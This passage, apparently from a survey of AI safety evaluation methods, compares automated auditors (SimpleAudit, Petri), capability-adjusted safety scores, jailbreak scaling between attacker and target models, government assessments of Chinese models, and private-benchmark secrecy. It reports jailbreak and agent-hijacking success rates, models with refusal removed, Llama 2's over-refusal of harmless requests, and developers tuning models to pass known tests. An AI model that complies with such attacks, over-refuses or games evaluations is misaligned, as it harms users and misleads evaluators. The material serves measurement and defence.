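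Of Petri's 38 default dimensions, 13 never registered anything in these scenarios, and only 14 clearly varied with abliteration or the target's size, four of them only with size. Anyone who wants to rank models with Petri therefore has to choose which dimensions to use, and should do so before seeing the results. SimpleAudit avoids this choice by fixing one score in advance.

### How much of the score comes from the target

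Gautam and colleagues used analysis of variance to estimate how much scores vary with the target, the auditor and the judge. They report partial η² (eta squared), which compares the variation linked to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

partial η² = SS(factor) ÷ (SS(factor) + SS(unexplained))

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. Partial η² was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each value leaves out the variation due to the other two factors, and all three count the same unexplained variation, so they are not shares of a whole and add up to 1.05.

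In a rough conversion that treats the three factors as independent, the target accounts for about 38% of the variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%. The remaining 36% is unexplained.

These figures pool normal and abliterated models, but a buyer would usually choose among normal ones. For normal models, partial η² was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, or roughly 50%, 23% and 18% of the variance. The target still ranks first, but its confidence interval slightly overlaps the auditor's.

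The target's partial η² is lower in the pooled analysis than for normal models alone, even though pooling adds the large gap between normal and abliterated models. Unexplained variation must therefore have grown proportionally more than variation between targets. This may be because auditors and judges affect results more for normal models than for abliterated ones. The analysis has no term for effects that differ between targets, so it would count that difference as unexplained variation.

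### Why judge effects mostly cancel and auditor effects do not

If the same auditor and judge handle two targets, any effect that shifts both scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose model A scores 60 and model B scores 45. A judge ten points harsher on both would give them 50 and 35, and the gap would still be 15 points.

An auditor that lowered every score by ten points would also leave the gap between two models unchanged. But a stronger auditor usually lowers some scores more than others. It can greatly lower the score of a model that had been resisting and only slightly lower the score of one that was already failing. If A's score falls from 60 to 12 and B's from 45 to 10, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 2.

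The larger Qwen judges often gave a different grade from GPT-5, but usually by only one step, and they seldom disagreed with it about whether a failure was severe. Gautam and colleagues did not measure how much of the judges' effect on scores cancels out when models are compared. Partial η² doesn't measure this, because it describes variation in the scores rather than in the differences between models.

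Judge effects do not cancel when a judge is more lenient with some targets than with others, as the judge-error formula showed for attack success rates. Anthropic found a possible case in its first Petri comparison, where GPT-5 as a judge rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but was closer to the other judges on the remaining models. Such a bias would affect a comparison between OpenAI and its competitors. SimpleAudit's validation couldn't reveal it, because all the targets were Qwen models.

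### When the auditor is too strong

SimpleAudit's most important result is that GPT-5, the strongest auditor the team tried, pushed the scores of all the normal models into a narrow band at the bottom of the scale, erasing the differences between them. Weaker auditors could still tell the models apart, so the similar scores did not mean that the models were equally safe.

Zhang and colleagues' most effective jailbreak prompts had a similar problem, separating fewer pairs of models than prompts of medium difficulty did. An adaptive auditor can make this worse, because it keeps trying other approaches when one fails. Someone who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible should use the strongest auditor available, but that auditor may be useless for ranking the models.

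When the team added GPT-5 as both auditor and judge, the choice of auditor came closer to mattering as much as the choice of target. Partial η² rose from 0.28 to about 0.39 for the auditor, while it fell from 0.52 to about 0.46 for the target and from 0.25 to about 0.18 for the judge.

The smaller auditors give weaker evidence. These are the AUROC values for normal and abliterated models with the two largest Qwen auditors:

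| Target size | 35B judge: 35B auditor | 35B judge: 122B auditor | 122B judge: 35B auditor | 122B judge: 122B auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 9B | 0.995 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 35B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the 35B judge, the stronger auditor reduced separation for every target. It lowered the normal models' scores, while the abliterated models' scores were already too low to fall much further. With the 122B judge there was no consistent pattern, and the confidence intervals are wide. The loss of separation is therefore clear only for GPT-5, which was probably far more capable than any of the targets.

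Gautam and colleagues recommend an auditor whose ability suits the range of targets. They warn that a weak auditor will not press the targets hard enough, but they never used an auditor weaker than its target, so this warning has less support than the rest of their advice. The warning may matter more for leading models, since an evaluator might not have a stronger model to question them.

An auditor's strength also depends on its instructions and on how well it handles its tools. With an earlier set of instructions, o4-mini drew out much more misaligned behavior than Petri's other auditors did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unreliable as an auditor. It confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

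Petri's comparisons average over several auditors, which reduces dependence on any one of them. But if one auditor drives every model to the lowest score, including it in the average shrinks the score differences the others found. Publishing separate results for each auditor would show this. An evaluator could also record how many messages the auditor needed before each target failed, which might distinguish models with the same final grade.

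### How many runs are enough

Because the conversation changes every time, a single run can be misleading. Gautam and colleagues compared the average of fewer runs with a ten-run reference. For normal models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. Abliterated models needed only three runs to come within 2 points.

The figure of 0.9 makes the scores look more stable than they are, because the nine runs are part of the ten-run reference. The average of nine runs picked at random from the ten should be one-ninth as far from the ten-run average as a single run is, however noisy the test. Dividing 8.3 by 9 gives 0.92, almost exactly the reported value.

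If the runs are independent, the ten-run average typically differs from the average of a very large number of runs by about 8.3 ÷ 3, or 2.8 points. This figure applies to individual scenarios, because the team measured stability for each scenario separately. The average over a whole set of scenarios should be steadier. Ten runs therefore seem reasonable for comparing models that are five or more points apart, but a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

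### Borealis and Gemma in Norwegian

The team then compared two families of models that an agency could run on its own computers, Borealis Instruct and Google's Gemma 3. Both come in versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so each Borealis model has a Gemma counterpart of equal size, though not necessarily equal ability. The test used 36 Norwegian scenarios, with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as auditor and judge. Each conversation had five turns, and each model had ten runs.

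The ± values are standard deviations across runs, and positive differences favor Borealis:

| Size | Borealis score | Gemma score | Difference, all scenarios | Difference, language scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.1 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| 4B | 27.9 ± 2.8 | 13.7 ± 1.4 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| 12B | 42.3 ± 4.4 | 35.3 ± 4.9 | +7.0 | −0.9 |
| 27B | 43.7 ± 5.0 | 37.6 ± 4.9 | +6.0 | +1.6 |

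At 1B, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors. Both models score so close to the bottom of the scale that the test could hardly have separated them. The differences at 4B, 12B and 27B are 14, 3.4 and 2.7 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be random variation between runs. With only one run of each model, the 27B pair would come out in the wrong order about one time in five.

Across all eight models, 23 of the 28 pairs have 95% intervals that do not overlap, a separability of 82%. Much of this separability comes from the wide range of model sizes. Borealis gains 23 points between 1B and 4B but only 1.4 between 12B and 27B, too little to separate those two versions. The intervals cover only variation between runs of the same 36 scenarios, and new scenarios could change the scores by more.

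The order changes in the language category, where Gemma leads at 1B and 12B and Borealis leads at 4B and 27B. Borealis has a higher rate of critical failures than Gemma at 1B, 12B and 27B, by 3.8, 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points. At 27B, Borealis therefore has the better average but more critical failures.

These reversals are too small to show that Gemma is safer on language. The published rates are consistent with eight language scenarios run ten times each, or 80 transcripts per model, so a difference of 3.8 points would be three extra critical failures. The safer conclusion is that the language scenarios don't separate the two families, except perhaps at 4B, and that Borealis's overall lead comes mainly from the other categories.

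Those leads were largest in healthcare and public services, where the 27B Borealis model was 8.2 points ahead in each. It had critical failures in 15.3% of all transcripts, compared with 22.8% for the 27B Gemma model. An agency choosing between the two for those services would have some reason to prefer Borealis. But the best score was only 43.7 out of 100, and Gautam and colleagues stress that the results don't establish that any model is safe to deploy.

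The comparison is weaker evidence about the two families in general. The lead averages 7.0 points over the four sizes, but it varies so much between sizes that the average is only 2.5 standard errors from zero. With four pairs, the average would have to be more than 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level.

The choice of scenarios can change a comparison far more than another ten runs would. In a separate experiment, the team tested Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 on several sets of scenarios with a fixed Qwen judge. At 27B parameters, Qwen led by an average of 16 points on the Norwegian sets and 62 on the English ones. The English sets also covered different topics, so language may not be the cause of the difference, and the judge may have favored Qwen models. The earlier analysis of variance couldn't detect the effect of changing sets because it used only one, with eight scenarios.

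### What outsiders can rerun

Outsiders can check SimpleAudit more fully than most other tests described so far. Gautam and colleagues have released the software, the scenarios, the raw records and the analysis code. Anyone can recalculate the published figures from the records. Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat the Qwen, Borealis and Gemma audits, because those models have downloadable weights.

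A rerun will produce different conversations, so outsiders should expect similar averages, not identical scores. It has to use the same auditor, judge, scenarios and settings, because Gautam and colleagues treat a change to any of these as a new test. Outsiders who suspect the original team chose a convenient auditor can substitute a stronger one and publish the result. The GPT-5 results are harder to repeat because they depend on OpenAI keeping the same version available.

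Petri's software and scenarios are public too, but the auditors and judges in Anthropic's comparisons were also commercial models that their developers can withdraw. Another obstacle is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) each audit uses. In the matched trial, a Petri run used about 717,000 tokens and a SimpleAudit run about 422,000, so ten runs per model would take about 7.2 million and 4.2 million.

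Public scenarios also let developers prepare for the test. Memorizing particular prompts would help less than on a fixed benchmark, because the auditor writes new messages each time. But a developer could run the same audits during training and teach its model to behave well in those situations. An evaluator could check for this by comparing scores on public and new private scenarios, as with AILuminate's two halves.

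## Comparing models of equal capability

The Borealis and Gemma comparison matched models by size rather than general ability, and ability affects safety scores. A more able model may refuse a disguised request because it understands what the user wants, which raises its score even if its developer did no extra work on safety. Ability can also lower a score. If a weak model agrees to write malicious code but produces nonsense, the judge will probably record a failed attack. A more able model that agrees just as often will write working code and get a lower safety score.

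Capability-matched comparisons try to remove these effects, either by comparing only models of equal ability or by adjusting the scores statistically.

### How much safety tests measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely scores on common safety tests track general capability. "Safetywashing" is the researchers' word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

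They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out the most. The capability score of model i is the weighted sum

c(i) = Σ w(j) × z(i, j)

where z(i, j) is the model's rescaled result on test j and w(j) is the weight of that test. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

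The team then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test. They scored every test so that higher means safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to look safer.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
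| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Adversarial NLI | Language inference on items written to fool models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, optimized attacks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 |
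| HarmBench, human-written attacks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| HarmBench, attacks written by a model | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are nearly capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests largely track capability, and they found similar correlations with the computation used to train the models. Adversarial NLI, whose items were collected by attacking models, mostly measured capability by 2024, and other tests built this way may end up doing the same.

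The jailbreak tests are the closest to the tests in earlier sections, and capability mattered less for them. With 26 models, a correlation with capability has to be stronger than about 0.39 in either direction to be significant. Only the correlation for attacks written by a model is that strong, and it is barely above the threshold. Even there, capability accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the models' ranks, compared with about two thirds for ETHICS. Adjusting for capability would therefore change a ranking on ETHICS far more than a ranking on jailbreaks.

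These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the relationship may have changed since. In Gray Swan's second contest, in 2026, the link between ability and safety was weak and in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as developers adopt new training methods.

### Three ways to match

The most direct method is to compare the safety of models with equal capability scores. An index from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, could be used to find such models. CAISI fits the Rasch model to the results of many capability tests and scores each AI model on a scale where 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 ± 28 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. On a task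 that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 57% of the time. The two would make a good pair for a safety comparison, but CAISI compared only their running costs.

Whether two models match in capability depends on the tests used to calculate the index. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro is about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's tests, some of which are secret, V4 Pro is closer to the older GPT-5, and Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro. Models with equal overall scores can also differ by subject, so an evaluator comparing refusals of hacking requests should match models on hacking ability.

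Close pairs are rare. A second method, regression, can use every model. The evaluator fits a line that predicts the safety score from the capability score, then compares the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose that on an invented safety test, models from many companies follow the line 40 + 0.5 × capability. Developers A and B have two models each:

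| Model | Capability | Safety score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 78 | 80 | −2 |
| A2 | 90 | 81 | 85 | −4 |
| B1 | 40 | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| B2 | 50 | 69 | 65 | +4 |

A's models average 79.5 and B's average 67.5, so A leads by 12 points. But A's models are also 40 points more capable on average, which predicts a 20-point lead on this test. After adjusting for capability, B leads by 8 points.

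The reversal depends on which line is used. These four models also lie exactly on the line 54 + 0.3 × capability, so an evaluator who fitted a line to them alone would find no difference between the developers. The line should therefore come from a wider group of models. Because A and B have no models of similar capability, the comparison also assumes that the relationship stays linear between 50 and 80. With only two models per developer, B's 8-point lead is imprecise. If models typically fall 6 points from the line, the lead has a standard error of about 6 points, not counting error in the line itself.

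A third method compares a model with an altered version of itself that has the same ability. The SimpleAudit study, for example, used copies with refusal removed, and a developer could test a model with and without its filters. If ordinary tests confirm that the alteration left ability unchanged, any difference in the safety score comes from the alteration. This can show that a test responds to safety, or how much a particular safeguard adds. It can't compare two developers directly, because outsiders can't apply one company's safety training to another company's model.

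Ren and colleagues doubt that evaluators will keep adjusting scores for ability. They point out that early research on models' robustness to corrupted data used measures that controlled for ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They would prefer tests designed not to measure ability.

Some measures of calibration also reward accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds calibration error to a second term, which for a perfectly calibrated model with confidence c is c(1 − c). A model that gives every answer with 95% confidence and gets 95% right scores about 0.05, while one that does the same at 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had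 a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for performance on a measure of calibration error alone.

### When adjustment hides real safety

Adjusting scores for capability can remove differences in safety that matter to users. If a model refuses more attacks because it understands them better, those refusals protect people as well as any others. In the invented example, a company choosing a chatbot should prefer developer A, whose models pass more items.

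The adjusted score estimates how much safer a model is than its capability alone would predict. A regulator who wants to know which developer does better safety work needs this score, as does anyone trying to predict how B's models will compare once they are as capable as A's.

Adjusting for capability can also mislead if safety work changes the capability score. A cautious model may refuse some capability questions, especially on biology or hacking, and so look less able than it is. If safety scores rise with ability, the fitted line then predicts too low a safety score for that model, and its residual makes it look safer for its ability than it is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reduced this problem by running the capability tests on versions of closed American models with their external filters switched off.

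Neither the raw nor the adjusted score measures total risk. The WMDP results suggest that a more capable model has more dangerous knowledge to reveal, so each of its failures could do more harm.

### The gap between attacker and target

The attacker's ability matters too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used 22 attackers, which they had further trained not to refuse, and 29 targets, including Gemini, Claude and OpenAI models. Each attacker tried four published methods on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 tries per goal, and the team kept the best method's success rate.

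More capable attackers succeeded more often. The rank correlation between an attacker's average success rate and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was above 0.84. More capable targets were generally harder to break, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert the attacker's MMLU-Pro score a and the target's score t to log odds and take the difference, called the capability gap:

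δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

They then fit a line for each target, which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to success rates:

ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = kδ + b

The study's forecasts use the median values k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, like the strongest one in the study, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 34% on a target that scores 60% and 9% on a target that scores 80%. Both targets follow the same curve, so neither has stronger safeguards than its ability would predict, but a test with this attacker alone would make the second look much safer.

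The curve's shape may also explain why GPT-5 was a poor auditor for ranking models in the SimpleAudit study. If an attacker is far more capable than every target, all the targets fall on the flat upper part of the curve, where attack success rates are high and similar. With whole curves, evaluators can instead compare success rates against each target at the same capability gap. In Panfilov and colleagues' results, attackers needed a bigger capability advantage over Llama 3 models than over Qwen2.5 models for the same success rate, which suggests that Llama 3 had stronger safeguards.

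The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, all early models, were much harder to break than their ability predicted, so they would have large favorable residuals in a regression. Panfilov and colleagues think Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks, which is the kind of safety work a residual should reflect. But Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, so a good residual can also come from excessive caution.

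Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets resist attacks better, and they say this agrees with *Safetywashing*. But *Safetywashing* appears to show the opposite, because its jailbreak scores are higher for safer models and correlate negatively with capability. Early Llama models, which are robust for their capability, may explain part of the conflict. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of their main fit, while *Safetywashing* included at least two. The attacks also differed. *Safetywashing* used prompts prepared in advance, while Panfilov and colleagues' attackers could revise theirs in response to the target.

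The study is a better guide to models than to finished products, because the team gave every target the same safety instructions, taken from Llama 2. MMLU-Pro is only a rough measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on its social science questions than on its science and mathematics questions, perhaps because attacking a chatbot depends partly on persuasion.

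If the curve holds, human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them in ability. This forecast assumes that people attack much as the four automated methods do, but people can reuse a trick they discover on one goal for the next.

### The US government's comparisons

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes a 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic.

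With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The summary doesn't give the rates behind this ratio, so they could be 12% and 1% or 84% and 7%. It also pools the American models, so it distinguishes DeepSeek from them as a group but can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic did better.

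NIST's summary mentions similar capability only when it compares costs. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. Separate safety results for these two models would have allowed a comparison of safety at similar capability.

A difference in ability probably doesn't explain much of the gap between 94% and 8%. Using the median slope from Panfilov and colleagues, a gap that large would require a difference in capability equal to that between solving 50% and 95% of a test's tasks. NIST reports that the best American model had its largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. This is only a rough check, since Panfilov's curve describes attackers that adapt and CAISI used a ready-made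 jailbreak. DeepSeek models also did badly on FORTRESS and in Gray Swan's second contest.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes closer to a matched comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The safety tests also included Claude Opus 4.6.

The safety results were mixed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated attacker tailored its attempts to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

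CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models without any added filters. That is a realistic comparison for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It is a weaker test of the developers' safety training, because Claude had filters that GLM-5.2 lacked. CAISI acknowledges that results through Z.ai's own service might differ.

The test of malicious hacking requests was also small, with only 30 requests. At a compliance rate of 10%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, so only large differences between models would be clear. CAISI published exact figures for the capability tests but mostly charts for the safety tests, and it keeps the safety prompts private.

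A joint assessment later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), shows why safety comparisons have to account for ability. It found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting to build exploits. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the best models did in 20 tasks on average, so a test that counted only such exploits would have given Kimi K3 a perfect safety score.

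CAISI's independence is open to question because its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models himself, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare and notes that the report contains no evidence of malicious code or backdoors in DeepSeek's models. The lack of such evidence is a fair objection to calling the models hostile, but it doesn't contradict the jailbreak results, which concern weak safeguards.

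An evaluator with a national interest can also favor its own side by choosing which tests to run. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but NIST's summary includes no similar test for American political narratives. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, CAISI built the test itself because no standard one existed.

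Some of CAISI's later findings favor Chinese models, which makes simple bias less likely. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and said it had committed to its capability tests before seeing the results. If CAISI also committed in advance to which models it would compare in its safety tests and which filters it would leave on, it would answer part of the objection without publishing any prompts.

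## What secrecy costs in trust and repeatability

CAISI keeps its safety prompts secret, and MLCommons, Scale AI, Gray Swan and FAR.AI hold back at least some of their material. Anyone who uses their scores has to take part of the result on trust. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the owner keeps a test's content secret but publishes its design.

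### Secret content, public design

A test's content is what someone needs to run it: the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the formula that turns the results into a score. Its design is a statement of what the test should measure and evidence that the scores do measure it. For a safety test, that evidence could be a study showing that models with better scores cause less harm in use.

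Evaluators keep test items secret because developers can't tune a model to items they can't predict. Suppose a model fails 10% of a 400-item test. If the developer can see the items, it can train the model to pass the 40 it failed and get a perfect score. If the evaluator instead draws the 400 items from a secret pool of 12,000, the model has about 1,200 failures in the pool. Fixing 40 of them lowers its expected failure rate only from 10% to 9.7%, so the developer has to make the model safer across the whole pool.

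Truong and colleagues support this with economic theory. In one model, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results. The people being evaluated then spread their effort over everything it might reward. This can work better than any open scheme if those people dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the case for secrecy depends on the assumption that developers would use published prompts to raise their scores without making their models safer. If training on the prompts made models refuse similar requests in general, publishing them would do some good. Truong and colleagues also cite work in which people pool their results to infer a hidden rule, and some groups learn more than others. Similarly, a company that submits ten models to a fixed secret test could learn more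 about it than a company that submits one.

Truong and colleagues count scoring rules as content, which they say should be secret, but elsewhere they want scoring methods to be public. Publishing the formula seems better for most safety tests, because readers need it to understand the score, and knowing that a score is an average doesn't tell a developer which requests to train on.

### Five tests compared

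Truong and colleagues apply their distinction to five tests, one of them for people:

| Test | Run by | Who holds the items | What is public | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition tests | NIST | NIST, often even after a test ends | Protocols, error rates, studies of demographic bias | Outside researchers can examine the methods and reports |
| SAT | College Board | College Board | Test specifications, studies of how scores predict college grades | Outside specialists review items and fairness |
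| SEAL leaderboards | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scores and descriptions of methods | External review was planned |
| Chatbot Arena | LMSys | Users write the prompts | Ranking method, many prompts and votes | Anyone, for the released data |
| HELM | Stanford | Everyone | Nearly all prompts, responses and scoring code | Anyone |

NIST and the College Board come closest to the proposed compromise. NIST also has no commercial stake in which company wins, and no single student or school that pays for the SAT matters much to the College Board. Scale AI, by contrast, sells training data to some of the companies it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI and Cohere (Bansal and Maini, 2025, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*).

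Chatbot Arena shows that a test can be unfair even when its method is public. Users compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better response. According to press reports that Truong and colleagues cite, Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors above their true level by luck.

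Truong and colleagues rate the publicity of Scale AI's design "low–moderate" because, in their view, Scale publishes only broad task categories. That rating is too harsh for the 2024 leaderboard of human-written attacks. On its method page, Scale AI defines each kind of harm and gives borderline cases, such as phishing emails, which count as general harm but not high harm. It also reports the average prompt length (290 characters) and says that prompts of 1,000 to 1,999 characters tended to work best. Finally, it explains the rule for counting a violation, which Truong and colleagues' definition treats as content.

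The page gives much less evidence that the scores are valid. Scale AI doesn't report how often its reviewers agreed, or whether a model with fewer violations is safer in real use. It also shared statistics on which tactics worked against each model only with developers, saying attackers could use them, but this meant the companies it ranked learned more about the results than buyers did. "Moderate" would be a fairer rating for this leaderboard, although Truong and colleagues rated Scale's leaderboards as a group, and the others may reveal less.

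### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders found several of the problems described in earlier sections only because they could read the prompts or responses. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, showed that some supposedly harmful prompts were harmless. With a secret test, outsiders can't look for such prompts, check the judge's decisions, see whether the ranking changes with a different system prompt, or look for items that suit one company's models.

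FrontierMath, a mostly secret test of advanced mathematics, shows how many faulty items can go unnoticed. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, announced it in November 2024. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. Only 12 problems in the corrected set are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors.

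Favoritism is harder to detect in safety tests than in tests with right answers, such as mathematics, because whether a response is harmful is often a matter of judgment. Bansal and Maini worry about companies that both supply training data and run private tests, because the same employees may write answers for a client's model and later judge it. Those employees may prefer the model simply because it writes the way they do.

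To test this, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the employees of two such companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies on 805 new queries. Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o chose the Claude-trained copy 49% of the time.

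Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Both figures come from the same disagreement, since Claude chose the Claude-trained copy 93 more times than GPT-4o did. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of judge matters, but it can't show which judge was biased. Human employees may behave differently. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's rankings. A model from OpenAI, one of Scale's customers, had the worst result on the 2024 safety leaderboard.

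### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, also led to a dispute about who could see a private test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the test. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

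In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material, and pointed to a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. bruce noted in another forum post, *bruce's shortform*, that this set did not exist yet. Epoch later said it was finalizing 50 holdout problems and that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this arrangement, arguing in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company that has the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them.

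Epoch has since published the comparison that would help reveal such training. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports separate results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on problems with and without solutions available to OpenAI:

| Part of the test | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4, the hardest problems | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

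Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3 the gap is 10 points with a standard error of about 7.5, so this comparison could reliably detect an unfair advantage only if it were at least about 15 points. On Tier 4, Epoch withheld the 20 problems as well as their solutions, which answers Romer's objection for that part. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those problems than on the others, the opposite of what training on the others would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had not seen five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs.

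These results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the withheld problems may differ in difficulty from the rest. Epoch AI could check this by publishing the same breakdown of scores for another company's model. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI promises on its *FrontierMath* page to sell access to its answer-checking programs on equal terms, with no exclusive deals. That removes one source of unfairness, although developers would still be paying the test's owner.

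### Logged prompts and retired models

Even an independent owner can lose control of its prompts. NIST avoids this because companies submit their face recognition algorithms to it. Chatbot developers rarely hand over their models' weights. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and developers also fear theft and misuse. The evaluator therefore must send each prompt to the developer's servers. Truong and colleagues point out that this is riskier than giving a student an exam, because a server can store every question exactly.

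*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is a set of ten research-level mathematics questions. While trying out questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, the researchers turned off the option that shared their chats for training. Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the researchers read the terms, OpenAI could keep a chat longer after removing the user's identity, and Google could keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers had read it.

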